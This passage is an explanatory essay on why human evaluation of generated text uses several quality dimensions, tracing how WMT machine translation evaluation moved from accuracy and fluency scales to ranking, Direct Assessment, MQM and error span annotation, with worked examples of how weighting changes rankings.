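# Why human evaluation of generated text uses several quality dimensions, and how to combine or report the results

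## What a quality dimension is, and why generated text has several

In human evaluation of generated text, people judge text produced by a computer system, such as a translation, a summary or a reply in a conversation. Researchers rely on it because one input usually allows many good outputs. Automatic metrics commonly compare an output with a reference answer, so they can give a good text a low score merely because it uses different words. Some researchers ask each person for a single score, while others ask separately about several qualities, such as whether a summary is true to its source and whether it reads well. Machine translation researchers have mostly settled on a single score, but those who study summarisation and dialogue usually ask about several qualities. This choice can change which system ranks first.

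Language models now judge generated text alongside people. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 for *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (NLG is natural language generation, the study of producing text by computer). The share of papers that used human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share that used a language model as judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. When researchers check the model's scores, they still compare them with human scores, as 16% of the 2025 papers did. Any confusion about what the human scores mean therefore carries over to the model's scores.

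### How an evaluation works

An evaluation begins with a set of items, such as sentences to translate or articles to summarise. Researchers run two or more systems on these items and give the outputs to raters, who may be experts, students, crowd workers or the researchers themselves. These evaluations are often small. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent papers on long-form generation, not including translation. Among the papers that gave figures, the median was three raters and 170 judged samples.

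Raters can record their judgments in several ways. In absolute rating, a rater gives a single output a value on a scale, such as 1 to 5. In ranking, the rater sees several systems' outputs for the same item and puts them in order; with only two outputs, this is a pairwise comparison. In error marking, the rater highlights incorrect words and labels each error by type and severity, and the researchers then convert the marks into a penalty. Yes-or-no judgments were the most common form in the papers that Mei and colleagues read (26%), followed by pairwise comparisons and scales of labelled options (22% each).

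A score for one output is a segment-level score. Averaging a system's scores over all its outputs gives a system-level score. A publisher deciding whether to print a particular translation needs the segment-level score, while a company choosing which translation system to buy needs the system-level score.

Raters disagree, and researchers report how much. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two raters gave the same answer, but two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If P is the observed share of agreement and C the share that chance would produce, kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mei and colleagues had several people read the same papers and answer questions about them. On the yes-or-no questions, their readers agreed 81% of the time,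 with a kappa of 0.51, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 61%. van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, found agreement figures mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 in a sample of papers from 2018, and only one paper in eight with a human evaluation reported any. A low figure is hard to interpret because the raters may have been careless, the question may have been vague, or people may differ about what makes a text good.

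Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers use it to compare an automatic metric with human scores, or scores on one quality with scores on another. Two sets of scores can correlate strongly across systems but only weakly across segments, because averaging each system's scores over many outputs removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

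The type of scale determines which arithmetic is valid on the scores. On an ordinal scale, a 4 is better than a 3, but by an unknown amount. On an interval scale, equal differences in score mean equal differences in quality. Suppose one system receives two ratings of 3 and another receives a 1 and a 5, so both average 3. If the scale is only ordinal, a researcher could renumber its five points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 without changing the raters' opinions, and the second system would then average 4 to the first system's 3. If the points were numbered 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5 instead, the first system would average 4 and the second 3. Anyone who averages ratings is therefore assuming something close to an interval scale, usually without saying so.

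### What counts as a dimension

A quality dimension is one respect in which a text can be better or worse, judged separately from the others. Many authors call it a "quality criterion". In *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) argue that the dimension should be kept separate from the way it is measured. To measure a dimension, a researcher has to decide whether to collect opinions or count something, whether to show output from one system at a time or several, and whether to assess the text itself or its effect on an outside task. The researcher also has to choose the raters, scales and wording. In one of their examples, one experiment timed people as they read descriptions, and another asked people how easily they had read an explanation. Both experiments concern how easy the text is to read, although they measure it differently.

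The same paper sorts dimensions by whether the rater judges the text's form, its content, or both together. It also sorts them by whether the rater has to consult the text alone, the text and the input it came from, or something outside both. The examples below come from that paper and from a larger taxonomy in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025).

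| What the rater judges | Against the text alone | Against the input | Against something outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Grammaticality | Match with a sentence structure that the input specifies | Adherence to an external set of syntactic rules |
| Content | Internal consistency | Meaning preservation | Factual accuracy |
| Both together | Readability | Translation accuracy | Usefulness for a task |

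In summarisation research, a summary is usually called consistent if the source supports everything it states. If a news article gives the wrong date for an election, a summary that repeats the date is consistent but false, while one that silently corrects it is true but inconsistent. Raters can judge consistency from the article alone, but they have to look up the election to judge whether the date is true. If raters are asked only whether a summary is "accurate", they have to choose between these two tasks themselves.

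Dimensions also differ in whether a text can reach a perfect score. For correctness dimensions, such as grammaticality, a text is as good as it can be when it contains no errors. Goodness dimensions, such as fluency, have no upper limit, because a text with no awkward phrases might still be more fluent, so raters can only compare texts. For feature dimensions, whether more is better depends on the system. A companion chatbot ought to be conversational, but this hardly matters in a flight-booking system. Humour suits a story generator but would be out of place in nursing reports. Combining these three types with the three parts of the text and the three frames of reference gives 27 groups of dimensions.

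The groups are not always clearly separated. The 2020 paper gives coherence as an example of a property of the whole output, since either form or meaning can detract from it. The 2025 taxonomy repeats this description but classifies coherence under content. If specialists who have spent years on the classification have trouble placing coherence, a crowd worker with a one-line definition probably will too.

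### The names researchers use

Names are a poor guide to which dimension an evaluation measured. The best evidence is *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 165 papers with human evaluations from the specialist conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, close to three per paper, and used 204 different names for them. The surveyors then tried to work out what the raters had judged, using the definitions, instructions and any other details in each paper, and grouped the evaluations into 71 distinct criteria.

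Papers use the same name for different criteria and also give the same criterion different names. "Fluency" corresponded to 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, among them grammaticality, readability and likeness to human writing; "readability" corresponded to ten and "coherence" to eight. Belz, Mille and Howcroft cite one author who used "coherence" for whether a poem has a thematic structure and others who used it for the grammaticality and fluency of a conversation. They also found "faithfulness", "content similarity" and "content preservation" all used for the correctness of a text's content relative to its input. In chatbot research, *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) counted more than 27 criteria and judged that nearly half of the evaluations of "fluency" were really about grammaticality or naturalness.

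Papers often don't give readers enough information to find out. Of the 478 evaluations in the survey, 98 did not name the criterion, 279 did not define it, and 311 did not report the question that raters answered. Some of the reported questions added to the confusion. Howcroft and colleagues found fifty that mentioned two or more criteria at once, such as asking raters to judge fluency by how grammatical and readable the text is.

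The figures of 71 and 15 are uncertain because they rest on the surveyors' reading of incomplete papers. In a trial before the final version of their guidelines, nine of them working alone reached an agreement of only 0.12 on which criterion a paper had measured (on Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and where 0 again means chance). The five who agreed best reached 0.25. The surveyors attribute this partly to the missing information and partly to cases where one name covered several criteria, so the low agreement is itself some evidence of how little the papers explain. Another team might well have counted 60 criteria or 90, but it seems safe to say that there are far more names than things measured.

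Papers have become better at naming the dimensions they evaluate. Mei and colleagues found that 98% of the papers they reviewed did so, but only about half gave any reason for choosing those dimensions, and a quarter justified the choice by citing earlier work. Papers on the same task still differed widely in what they measured.

The most sustained attempt at a remedy is QCET, a taxonomy that Belz, Mille and Thomson published in 2025. Presenting an earlier version in *QCET*, Belz, Mille and colleagues conceded that the original list of standard criteria had been unwieldy and hard to learn. The new version draws on 933 evaluations, 478 from the older survey and 455 from recent papers across language processing, and has 114 standard criteria. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) count 111 in the extended version, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*. Their approach,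 which they call descriptive, is to group evaluations that assess the same thing and use the majority's name for it where they can, without ruling on what researchers should measure.

Every definition states what a better system does. For grammaticality, a better system "produces texts with fewer grammatical errors". For coherence, it produces outputs whose contents fit together better. The definition of fluency is circular, since it says that a better system produces more fluent outputs, but a note explains that fluent text flows and readers can take it in without being made to stop. The notes also distinguish fluency from readability, since a string of very short, repetitive sentences would do well on readability but badly on fluency.

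The 455 recent evaluations contained only 19 criteria that the taxonomy lacked, nearly all from automatic metrics, which suggests that the taxonomy covers most of what researchers ask people to judge. Yang and colleagues used language models to help sort the criteria from a much larger collection into QCET, but still had to add six entries and a separate category for overall quality. With a standard list, researchers can tell whether two evaluations are comparable. *HEDS 3.0* (2024) similarly standardizes reporting with a form on which researchers record the details of a human evaluation. Even with these tools, raters who receive careful definitions of two criteria may give both the same scores.

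### The argument for several dimensions

It makes sense to score dimensions separately because a text has to meet several requirements and can meet one while failing another. Users value these requirements differently, so no single ordering of texts from best to worst serves every user.

Few people would dispute that a good text must meet several requirements. Van der Lee and colleagues borrow from the study of writing the definition that a text is good if it conveys the writer's intention. To do that, the writer has to achieve a goal while meeting the reader's expectations, choose language that fits the goal, and avoid errors. In an example from the 2025 taxonomy paper, a company that generates short hotel descriptions might want good English, the main selling points, few mistakes and a length close to some target. The number of requirements depends on the task and on how finely one divides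 them, but no practical evaluation could use all 114 criteria.

A text can meet one requirement and fail another. Suppose the source text states that a council rejected a plan for a bridge on Tuesday. The sentence "On Tuesday the council approved plans for a new bridge" is fluent but false, while "The plan of bridge, council on the Tuesday it did reject" is clumsy but true. Fluency and accuracy are logically independent over most of their range, though a text too garbled to understand conveys nothing that could be accurate.

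Logically independent qualities may still vary together in the texts that real systems write and in the scores that real raters give, which is what matters for an evaluation. Belz, Mille and Howcroft cite mixed evidence on whether they do. In a study of computer-written weather forecasts, automatic metrics correlated highly with human scores for fluency but not with human scores for the accuracy of the weather information. If the two sets of human scores had been nearly identical, the metrics would have correlated with both or neither. But they also note that other evaluations often produced correlations between 0.93 and 0.99 for qualities as different as readability and similarity of meaning, even when researchers had collected the scores separately to keep raters from conflating them. Either systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at the other, or raters have trouble telling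 the qualities apart, and deciding which requires statistical tests of the ratings.

The requirements sometimes conflict. Van der Lee and colleagues describe a system that has to report a large and varied body of data in a short text. Past a certain point, including more of the information makes the sentences more convoluted and the text harder to read, so someone has to decide how to balance content against readability.

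The claim that users value the requirements differently is plausible, but it is less well supported than it looks because most of the examples in this literature compare different tasks. Accuracy matters greatly in a weather report, for instance, while coherence and fluency mattered little for PARRY, a chatbot from the early 1970s that simulated a person with paranoid schizophrenia. Such cases show that different tasks need different tests, but not that two readers of the same summary would judge it differently. Readers might do so if their circumstances differ. A journalist who will check a summary against the article anyway may care most about not having to rewrite it, while a doctor with no time to open the article needs to be able to trust what it states. Users may also agree more than the claim implies. Van der Lee and colleagues point out that two texts that differ in fluency might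 do their job equally well, so long as both reach some minimum. If most users want "fluent enough" and then care only about accuracy, they will rank texts in largely the same order.

The conclusion also needs a condition that the argument leaves out: users' priorities affect the ranking only where the systems trade one quality against another. Suppose three summarisers are scored from 1 to 5. System A averages 4.6 for fluency and 3.4 for consistency, system B averages 3.8 and 4.3, and system C averages 3.5 and 3.2. The journalist has reason to prefer A and the doctor has reason to prefer B, but neither has reason to prefer C, which scores lower than both on both qualities. If B had scored 4.7 for fluency, it would have been everyone's first choice, and a single ranking would have done no harm at the top of the table. Whether competing systems do trade off is an empirical question, and the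 answer can vary between tasks and between generations of systems.

### Whether overall quality is a quantity of its own

Some researchers reject the argument for several dimensions. They hold that a good text is one that conveys its intention, so quality is one thing and can be measured by asking about it directly. Van der Lee and colleagues describe this option, which treats quality as a primitive, alongside the more usual one of building it up from separate criteria. The high correlations between criteria support the single question, because if raters give nearly the same answer to four questions, three of them are a waste of money. Many researchers do ask about quality as a whole. The 2021 chatbot survey found 40 papers that used "overall quality", and the plain quality of outputs was the third most frequent criterion in the survey by Howcroft and colleagues.

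The opposing view is that an overall communicative goal is usually too abstract to measure directly, so researchers should identify separate criteria and weight them by how much each contributes to the goal. Van der Lee and colleagues, who attribute this view to a 2014 paper by Hastie and Belz, also recommend separate criteria, but they note that the relation between any criterion and overall success may be far from linear.

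The objection seems right when someone has fixed the purpose. Belz, Mille and Howcroft describe a translation study that compared how much text an experienced translator could translate in a given time with how much machine output the same person could correct. The difference is a single number with a clear meaning. It reflects both mistranslations and clumsy phrasing, weighted by the time they take to correct. For a translation agency, this number is overall quality, and no list of dimensions would be a better basis for choosing a system.

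Evaluations of that kind are rare. Van der Lee and colleagues found three among the 2018 papers they examined, about 3%, compared with nearly 25% in an earlier survey covering 2005 to 2014. The great majority of overall scores come from raters who read a text they have no use for and say how good it is. Each rater then has to assume a purpose for the text, or at least decide how much a clumsy sentence matters compared with a false one. Howcroft and colleagues, drawing on van der Lee and colleagues, add that a question combining several criteria produces more varied answers because people weigh the criteria differently. An average of such scores is still informative, but it reflects the priorities of those raters, who may not resemble the system's users, and it doesn't show developers what to fix.

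So overall quality is meaningful relative to a purpose, and the dispute is largely about how often that purpose can be left unstated. When nearly everyone wants the same thing from a text, asking for an overall score without stating a purpose may work quite well.

### Why tasks might differ

The split between translation and the other tasks may arise because the source text determines almost all of a translation's content. The translator may not leave out a dull paragraph or add a helpful one, and readers with different interests still want the meaning of the original in good language. A summary must also be true to its source, but its writer has to choose which small part of the content to keep. An investor and an employee reading about a company's results could reasonably want different summaries, both accurate. A conversational reply has no fixed content. After "I've just moved to Lisbon",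 a question about the new flat, a restaurant tip and a joke about the hills are all acceptable, and which is best depends on the person and the mood.

In the 2020 classification's terms, translation leans towards correctness dimensions, where quality is mostly the absence of errors. Summarisation adds dimensions of goodness, which have no clear upper limit, such as how well the summary selects what matters. Dialogue adds features, such as humour, that some users want more of and others less. When the input determines less of the content, reasonable users have more room to disagree about quality, and more information is lost in a single score.

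The criteria that researchers choose fit this picture. In the papers that Yang and colleagues analysed, translation accuracy was the criterion most strongly associated with translation. For summarisation it was the absence of redundancy, with omissions and factual truth becoming more common in recent years, and for dialogue it was engagingness and appropriateness. But convention could produce the same pattern, because these figures reflect what researchers decided to ask. The single score could also have more mundane explanations. Translation papers were about half as likely as others to include any human evaluation, which may mean that translation researchers rely on automatic metrics and want human scores in the same form, one number per system. Cost could also be enough to explain it, since paying a rater to give one score is cheaper than paying for four.

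This explanation is a hypothesis that can be tested. If it is right, raters should agree more about whether a summary is consistent with its source than about whether it selected the right content. Ranking translation systems by accuracy should give much the same order as ranking them by fluency, and overall scores of chatbots should shift when the raters or the purpose change. Kinds of translation that are less constrained by the source, such as subtitles with a strict length limit, advertising copy or verse, should need several dimensions after all.

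Even in translation, people can disagree about how to weigh different kinds of error. The source text fixes what the ideal output would convey, so everyone counts a departure from it as a loss. But that doesn't settle how many awkward phrases are as bad as one mistranslation. A reader who wants the gist of a foreign news story may well answer that differently from a publisher.

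## How machine translation came to use a single score

Translation researchers first scored several dimensions and moved to a single score in stages, the last in 2017. Their reasons were mostly practical. Raters disagreed with one another, judging took too long, and the money for a second scale could pay for judgments of more text instead. The only reason that concerned quality itself was that accuracy and fluency scores tended to rise and fall together. Newer methods collect far more detail from raters but still produce one number per segment, so someone has to decide how much each kind of error counts.

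### The first scales

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of scientists set up by the US government, published a report so sceptical about machine translation that the government sharply cut funding for research on it. The report also contains one of the earliest formal methods for judging translations. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), the method had two dimensions, intelligibility (whether a reader can understand the text) and fidelity (whether the text keeps the meaning of the source).

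In the early 1990s the US defence research agency ARPA organised a campaign to evaluate machine translation. The online bibliography *Evaluation Campaigns* lists it as the first to compare statistical systems with traditional rule-based ones. Evaluators judged adequacy, fluency and comprehension. Adequacy, like fidelity, is an older name for accuracy. ARPA's method also derived an overall quality score from the three dimensions, so evaluators have wanted a single score for nearly as long as they have used these scales.

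Most of the later history took place at WMT, an annual workshop, now a conference, where research groups run their systems on the same test texts and the organisers compare the results. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) describes WMT's first large-scale use of human raters, in 2006. The raters, mostly members of the competing teams, saw up to five systems' translations of a sentence together and gave each translation two scores.

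| Score | Accuracy: how much of the meaning is there | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

Raters received no other instructions, and they used the scales very differently. One rater's fluency scores averaged 2.33 and another's 3.67. Koehn and Monz also noticed that raters were using the scores to rank the translations they saw together. A rater would tend to give 5, 4 and 3 to one perfect translation and two flawed ones, but might give 4, 3 and 2 if all three were muddled. A 4 could therefore go to a slightly flawed translation in one set and a muddled one in another. To correct for this, the organisers subtracted each rater's average for the sentence, which left only how much better or worse each system did than the others on the screen.

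Almost all the raters reported trouble scoring consistently, and almost all said they would rather rank translations in future. A few wanted more dimensions and suggested splitting accuracy into whether the translation covers all the source words and whether it has the same meaning, including connotations. The organisers concluded that ranking looked more suitable than scoring from 1 to 5.

### The 2007 study

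A year later the organisers compared the alternatives. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign with translation between English and four other languages. More than 100 people spent 330 hours on it and made over 81,000 judgments. They scored accuracy and fluency on the five-point scales, ranked translations of whole sentences from best to worst, and ranked translations of short phrases that the organisers had highlighted. The organisers repeated a tenth of the items to measure each rater's consistency and drew 40% from a common pool to measure agreement between raters.

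Agreement on the two scales was poor. Two raters gave the same fluency score 40% of the time. Picking at random from five points would produce 20% agreement, so kappa is 0.25. The organisers also checked whether raters at least agreed on which of two translations should score higher.

| Type of judgment | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 40.0% | 20.0% | 0.250 |
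| Accuracy score | 38.0% | 20.0% | 0.226 |
| Order implied by fluency scores | 52.0% | 33.3% | 0.281 |
| Order implied by accuracy scores | 53.8% | 33.3% | 0.307 |
| Ranking of sentences | 58.2% | 33.3% | 0.373 |
| Ranking of phrases | 69.3% | 33.3% | 0.540 |

The study cites a common rule of thumb under which a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair". Agreement on both five-point scales falls in that range, but so does agreement on sentence ranking, although the study describes it as moderate. Ranking's advantage over accuracy scores also shrinks by more than half when the scores are used only to rank translations. So a good part of the disagreement about accuracy seems to have been about whether a translation kept "most" or "much" of the meaning. This is a problem with the scale, and it would have arisen with a single five-point score too.

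The other argument for ranking was speed. Raters took 26 seconds to give a sentence its two scores, 20 seconds to rank a sentence and 11 seconds to rank a phrase. Scoring was not slow per answer, since the 26 seconds produced two, but the organisers had little use for the second if they mainly wanted to know which system was best. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended replacing the scales with ranking.

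They also doubted the scales because systems' accuracy and fluency scores were closely correlated. For German to English, the correlation was 0.900 on news commentary and 0.893 on European Parliament speeches. Across the twelve combinations of language pair and text type for which they report correlations, it ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. They concluded that people have trouble separating accuracy from fluency and that the distinction "might be false".

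These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on between five and eight systems. The study used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the systems. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1). The figure of 0.900 comes from five systems, and this is how they scored:

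| System | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| SYSTRAN | 0.552 | 0.560 |
| University of Catalonia | 0.536 | 0.512 |
| University of Edinburgh | 0.508 | 0.536 |
| National Research Council, Canada | 0.459 | 0.429 |
| Saarland University | 0.278 | 0.341 |

The neighbouring systems Catalonia and Edinburgh swap places, so each has a rank difference (d) of 1 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. With five systems and no ties, this is the highest possible value below 1. Catalonia and Edinburgh are the only pair for which a user would have had to choose between accuracy and fluency. The correlations may also be higher because raters gave both scores on the same screen. Koehn and Monz mention that the organisers of another campaign, IWSLT, collected fluency scores first, without showing raters the source sentence.

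### Ranking, from 2008 to 2016

WMT dropped the two scales the next year. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) explains that the judgments had proved "slow and unreliable". WMT kept sentence ranking, which decided the official results until 2016.

Raters were asked to rank each whole sentence "from Best to Worst relative to the other choices", with ties allowed. The instruction didn't mention accuracy or fluency, so raters had to weigh the two themselves, and nobody recorded how.

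Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) report in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* that raters worked for about 39 days in total. Each ranking of five translations yields ten pairwise comparisons, and more when several systems have produced identical text. The TrueSkill algorithm estimated each system's strength from the resulting 569,287 comparisons.

Ranking never produced the agreement its supporters had hoped for. Kappa between raters was 0.37 for sentence ranking in 2007. It averaged 0.36 in 2016, after varying between 0.26 and 0.41 over the previous four years. The later campaigns estimated chance agreement from how often raters declared ties, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign of improvement over the decade. Ranking also couldn't show whether the best system was any good, because it only compared systems with each other.

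### Direct Assessment and the end of the fluency scale

Alongside the official ranking, the 2016 organisers tried out Direct Assessment (DA), which went back to scoring and, at first, to two dimensions, accuracy and fluency. A rater sees one translation at a time, so its score can't be affected by other translations shown beside it. For accuracy, the rater also sees a human reference translation in the same language and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well the system's output expresses the reference's meaning. For fluency, the rater sees only the output. Raters don't need to read the source language, so crowd workers can do the job.

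To screen out careless crowd workers, the organisers took some of a system's translations, replaced a run of words in each with a random phrase, and hid the damaged versions among the others. They counted only the scores of workers who reliably rated the damaged versions lower than the originals. That left 735 of the 1,307 people who rated accuracy and 380 of the 864 who rated fluency. The organisers then standardised each score using that worker's mean and standard deviation, so that scores from harsh and lenient raters could be averaged.

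Bojar and colleagues recommended ranking systems by accuracy and using fluency only to break ties, since a text can be perfectly fluent without conveying what the source says. Their results show that this choice could greatly affect a system's rank. Among ten systems translating Russian into English, the University of Edinburgh's neural system came first on fluency but sixth on accuracy. The rank correlation between the two dimensions, computed from the published scores, was 0.94 for Czech to English but only 0.61 for Russian to English.

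The accuracy scores from DA agreed closely with the official ranking, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.997 depending on the language pair. This is probably the best argument for a single dimension, because a fluency scale adds little if accuracy alone reproduces the order that people give when asked which translation is better. But one very bad system can inflate such a correlation. For Russian to English, the correlation was 0.96, and it drops to about 0.8 without the system that came last by a wide margin. Much of the remaining disagreement concerns a rule-based system from the company PROMT, which was fifth on accuracy but ninth on fluency and in the official ranking. This is a single case, and the two evaluations used different raters, but it is what we would expect if people who rank whole sentences give fluency some weight.

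In 2017, WMT made direct assessment (DA) of accuracy its official human evaluation method. Freitag and colleagues trace the change to earlier claims that a continuous scale makes raters more consistent and that fluency scores correlate highly with accuracy scores.

Graham, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Evaluation of Document-level Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, add an argument about cost. They were working on a related task, automatically predicting the quality of translated documents, and wanted DA scores to check the predictions against. They explain that DA originally included fluency to guard against a possible bias. Raters who judge accuracy by comparing a translation with a reference might favour translations that happen to be worded like it, while raters who judge fluency never see the reference. An experiment had since found no evidence of this bias, so they argue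 that a researcher with limited money should spend it on accuracy judgments for a larger test set.

The argument holds if detecting bias was the only use for fluency scores. Dropping them does save work, since fluency took up more than a quarter of all the DA judgments the organisers collected in the 2016 trial. But the argument doesn't cover whether fluency matters to readers, or whether it predicts anything that accuracy misses. Graham and colleagues allow that fluency scores could have other uses. Their argument is about how to spend additional money, and a developer who already knows that a system is accurate but stilted might well spend it differently.

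### Counting errors with MQM

By 2020 the best systems were so good that crowd workers' scores could be misleading. In WMT's official English to German results that year, one of the three professional human translations ranked last of ten, below seven machine translations. Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators re-evaluate the same outputs using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). European Union research projects had developed MQM in the 2010s as a general catalogue of translation errors from which users pick the categories they need.

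The translators worked through whole documents, so they could catch errors that only show up in context. They highlighted each error and gave it a category and a severity. The main categories were accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (conventions such as date formats). Major errors were actual mistakes in translation or grammar, minor errors were smaller imperfections, and neutral marks were for purely personal preferences. If a segment had more than five errors, they marked the five worst. If a segment was too garbled to pick out individual errors, they labelled the whole segment a non-translation.

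A formula then turned the marks into a penalty.

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

A segment's penalty is the sum of these weights, from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst. Three translators marked each segment, and its score is the average of the three penalties.

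Most of these numbers are judgment calls. Minor punctuation errors count for little because they rarely affect meaning and a program can easily correct them, but a missing comma that changes the meaning is a major error and counts for 5. Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of minor errors at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. The MQM standard recommends 10, but they chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. Those are good statistical reasons, but they don't show that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one.

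In the earlier example, a council rejected a plan. Translation A is fluent but says "approved" instead of "rejected", which is one major accuracy error. Translation B gets the meaning right but has four slightly awkward phrases, which are four minor fluency errors. Under the standard weights, A's penalty is 5 and B's is 4, so B is better. If a major error weighed 4, the two would tie, and any lower weight would put A ahead. The researchers tried several such weights. Differences in severity labels can also put A ahead. If two of the three translators label A's mistake major and the third labels it minor, A's average penalty is (5 + 5 + 1) / 3, or about 3.7, which is lower than B's even with the standard weights.

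Because a translator can mark no more than five errors in a segment, minor errors there add at most 5 points to the penalty, the same as one major error. Small flaws therefore can't outweigh a serious one in the same translator's marks for a segment, but they can over a whole document. For example, six awkward phrases spread over two sentences add more to the penalty than one reversed decision.

Apart from punctuation and non-translations, the weights don't depend on the category, so a major fluency error adds as many penalty points as a major accuracy error. Accuracy still affects the overall score more, because accuracy errors account for most of the penalty points. For eTranslation, one of the systems translating English into German, accuracy errors contributed 1.78 points per segment and fluency errors 0.56, so accuracy made up about three quarters of its total of 2.33. It ranked fourth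 on fluency, seventh on accuracy and sixth overall. Those ranks include the three human translations, all of which did better than every machine, so eTranslation was the most fluent machine but only the third best machine overall.

One can see the weighting at work by changing it. The published accuracy and fluency penalties add up to the total, give or take rounding, so it is simple to recompute the totals with fluency counting for half as much or three times as much. These are the four best machines (lower is better):

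| System | Accuracy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total, fluency × 0.5 | Total, fluency × 1 | Total, fluency × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 1.40 | 0.61 | 1.71 | 2.01 | 3.23 |
| OPPO | 1.63 | 0.62 | 1.94 | 2.25 | 3.49 |
| eTranslation | 1.78 | 0.56 | 2.06 | 2.34 | 3.46 |
| Tencent | 1.73 | 0.63 | 2.05 | 2.36 | 3.62 |

Tohoku's system stays first throughout. eTranslation rises from fourth to second as fluency gains weight, passing Tencent at about 0.7 times the normal fluency weight and OPPO at about 2.5 times. Some of these gaps are tiny, and I wouldn't choose a system based on them. But the example shows that a single MQM score depends on a decision about how much fluency should count, even when none of the weights is explicitly for fluency.

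MQM has a clear advantage over ranking and DA because it keeps a record of each error the annotators marked. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply others to the same data, or report accuracy and fluency separately. Freitag and colleagues recommend MQM partly for this reason, since different uses of a translation need different scoring.

It is less certain whether error marking improves the ranking itself. The same study had a separate group of professional translators give each segment one overall score from 0 to 6. For English to German, their scores put the ten translations in the same order as MQM, except that two neighbours, eTranslation and Tencent, swapped places. Both groups placed all three human translations at the top, including the one that had come last in the official results. Crowd workers using the same 0 to 6 scale put that translation fifth, behind two machines.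 The choice of raters therefore seems to have mattered more than error marking. In the swapped pair, the translators who gave overall scores preferred Tencent, which was slightly more accurate and less fluent than eTranslation. This could easily be chance, but the formula also gives that order when fluency counts for less.

### Error spans and an overall score

Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two approaches. Raters highlight errors and mark each as major or minor, as in MQM, but don't sort them into categories. They then score the whole segment from 0 to 100, as in DA. Marking the errors first makes raters read closely before they choose a score.

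ESA differs from MQM mainly in that the rater, rather than a formula, decides how much each error counts. Once translators have marked the errors in the two translations of the council's decision, MQM's formula always gives penalties of 5 and 4. Under ESA, one rater might give the translation that reverses the decision a 20 because the sentence is now false, while another gives it a 70 because only one word is wrong. This flexibility is useful because some major errors are much worse than others, which a fixed weight can't reflect. But the weights are hidden again, as they were in the years of ranking. And because the highlighted errors have no categories, researchers can't recover separate accuracy and fluency scores without classifying each error themselves.

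ESA is now WMT's usual method. The 2025 campaign used it for all but two of the language pairs that people evaluated. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned a contrastive evaluation based on ESA, in which raters would compare different systems' translations of the same text. Raters also made such comparisons in the 2006 campaign, but DA was designed to avoid them. The organisers also planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously broken ones, instead of first using automatic metrics to drop the weaker entries.

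The 2026 plan also widened what counts as an error. Koehn (2025) noted in the talk *20 Years of WMT* that nearly all the systems entered at WMT are now large language models. Such models can follow instructions as well as translate, so the plan called for each test text to come with instructions, such as to use a formal tone, follow a glossary, or keep the formatting code of a web page intact. Ignoring an instruction would count as a translation error.

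This makes a single score harder to interpret. An accurate, fluent translation can still break the web page it belongs to, which is a serious failure for the site's owner but may not matter to someone who only wants to read the article. Similarly, if a system is told to translate a slangy post formally but keeps the slang, the meaning is intact, and how much the tone matters depends on who asked for the translation. With ESA, each rater has to decide how many points to deduct for such failures, as well as how to weigh accuracy against fluency.

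## Whether accuracy and fluency in translation can share one score

In WMT's 2007 campaign, the systems with the best accuracy scores usually had the best fluency scores too. This pattern across whole systems can exist alongside a trade-off within a single sentence, where a translator often has to choose between an exact version that sounds stiff and a graceful one that leaves something out.

### Simpson's paradox

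In Simpson's paradox, two quantities are related in one way within every group but in the opposite way, or not at all, when the groups are combined. In the invented scores below, three sentences of different difficulty each have a literal, an intermediate and a free translation.

| Source sentence | Literal (accuracy, fluency) | Intermediate | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10, 8 | 9, 9 | 8, 10 |
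| Medium | 7, 5 | 6, 6 | 5, 7 |
| Hard | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |

Within each row, fluency falls by one point for each point that accuracy rises, so the correlation between them is −1. Across all nine translations it is +0.8, because translations of the easy sentence do well on both and translations of the hard one do badly on both. Both figures are correct, but only the correlation within a row helps someone decide how to translate a particular sentence.

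### Translations of the same sentence

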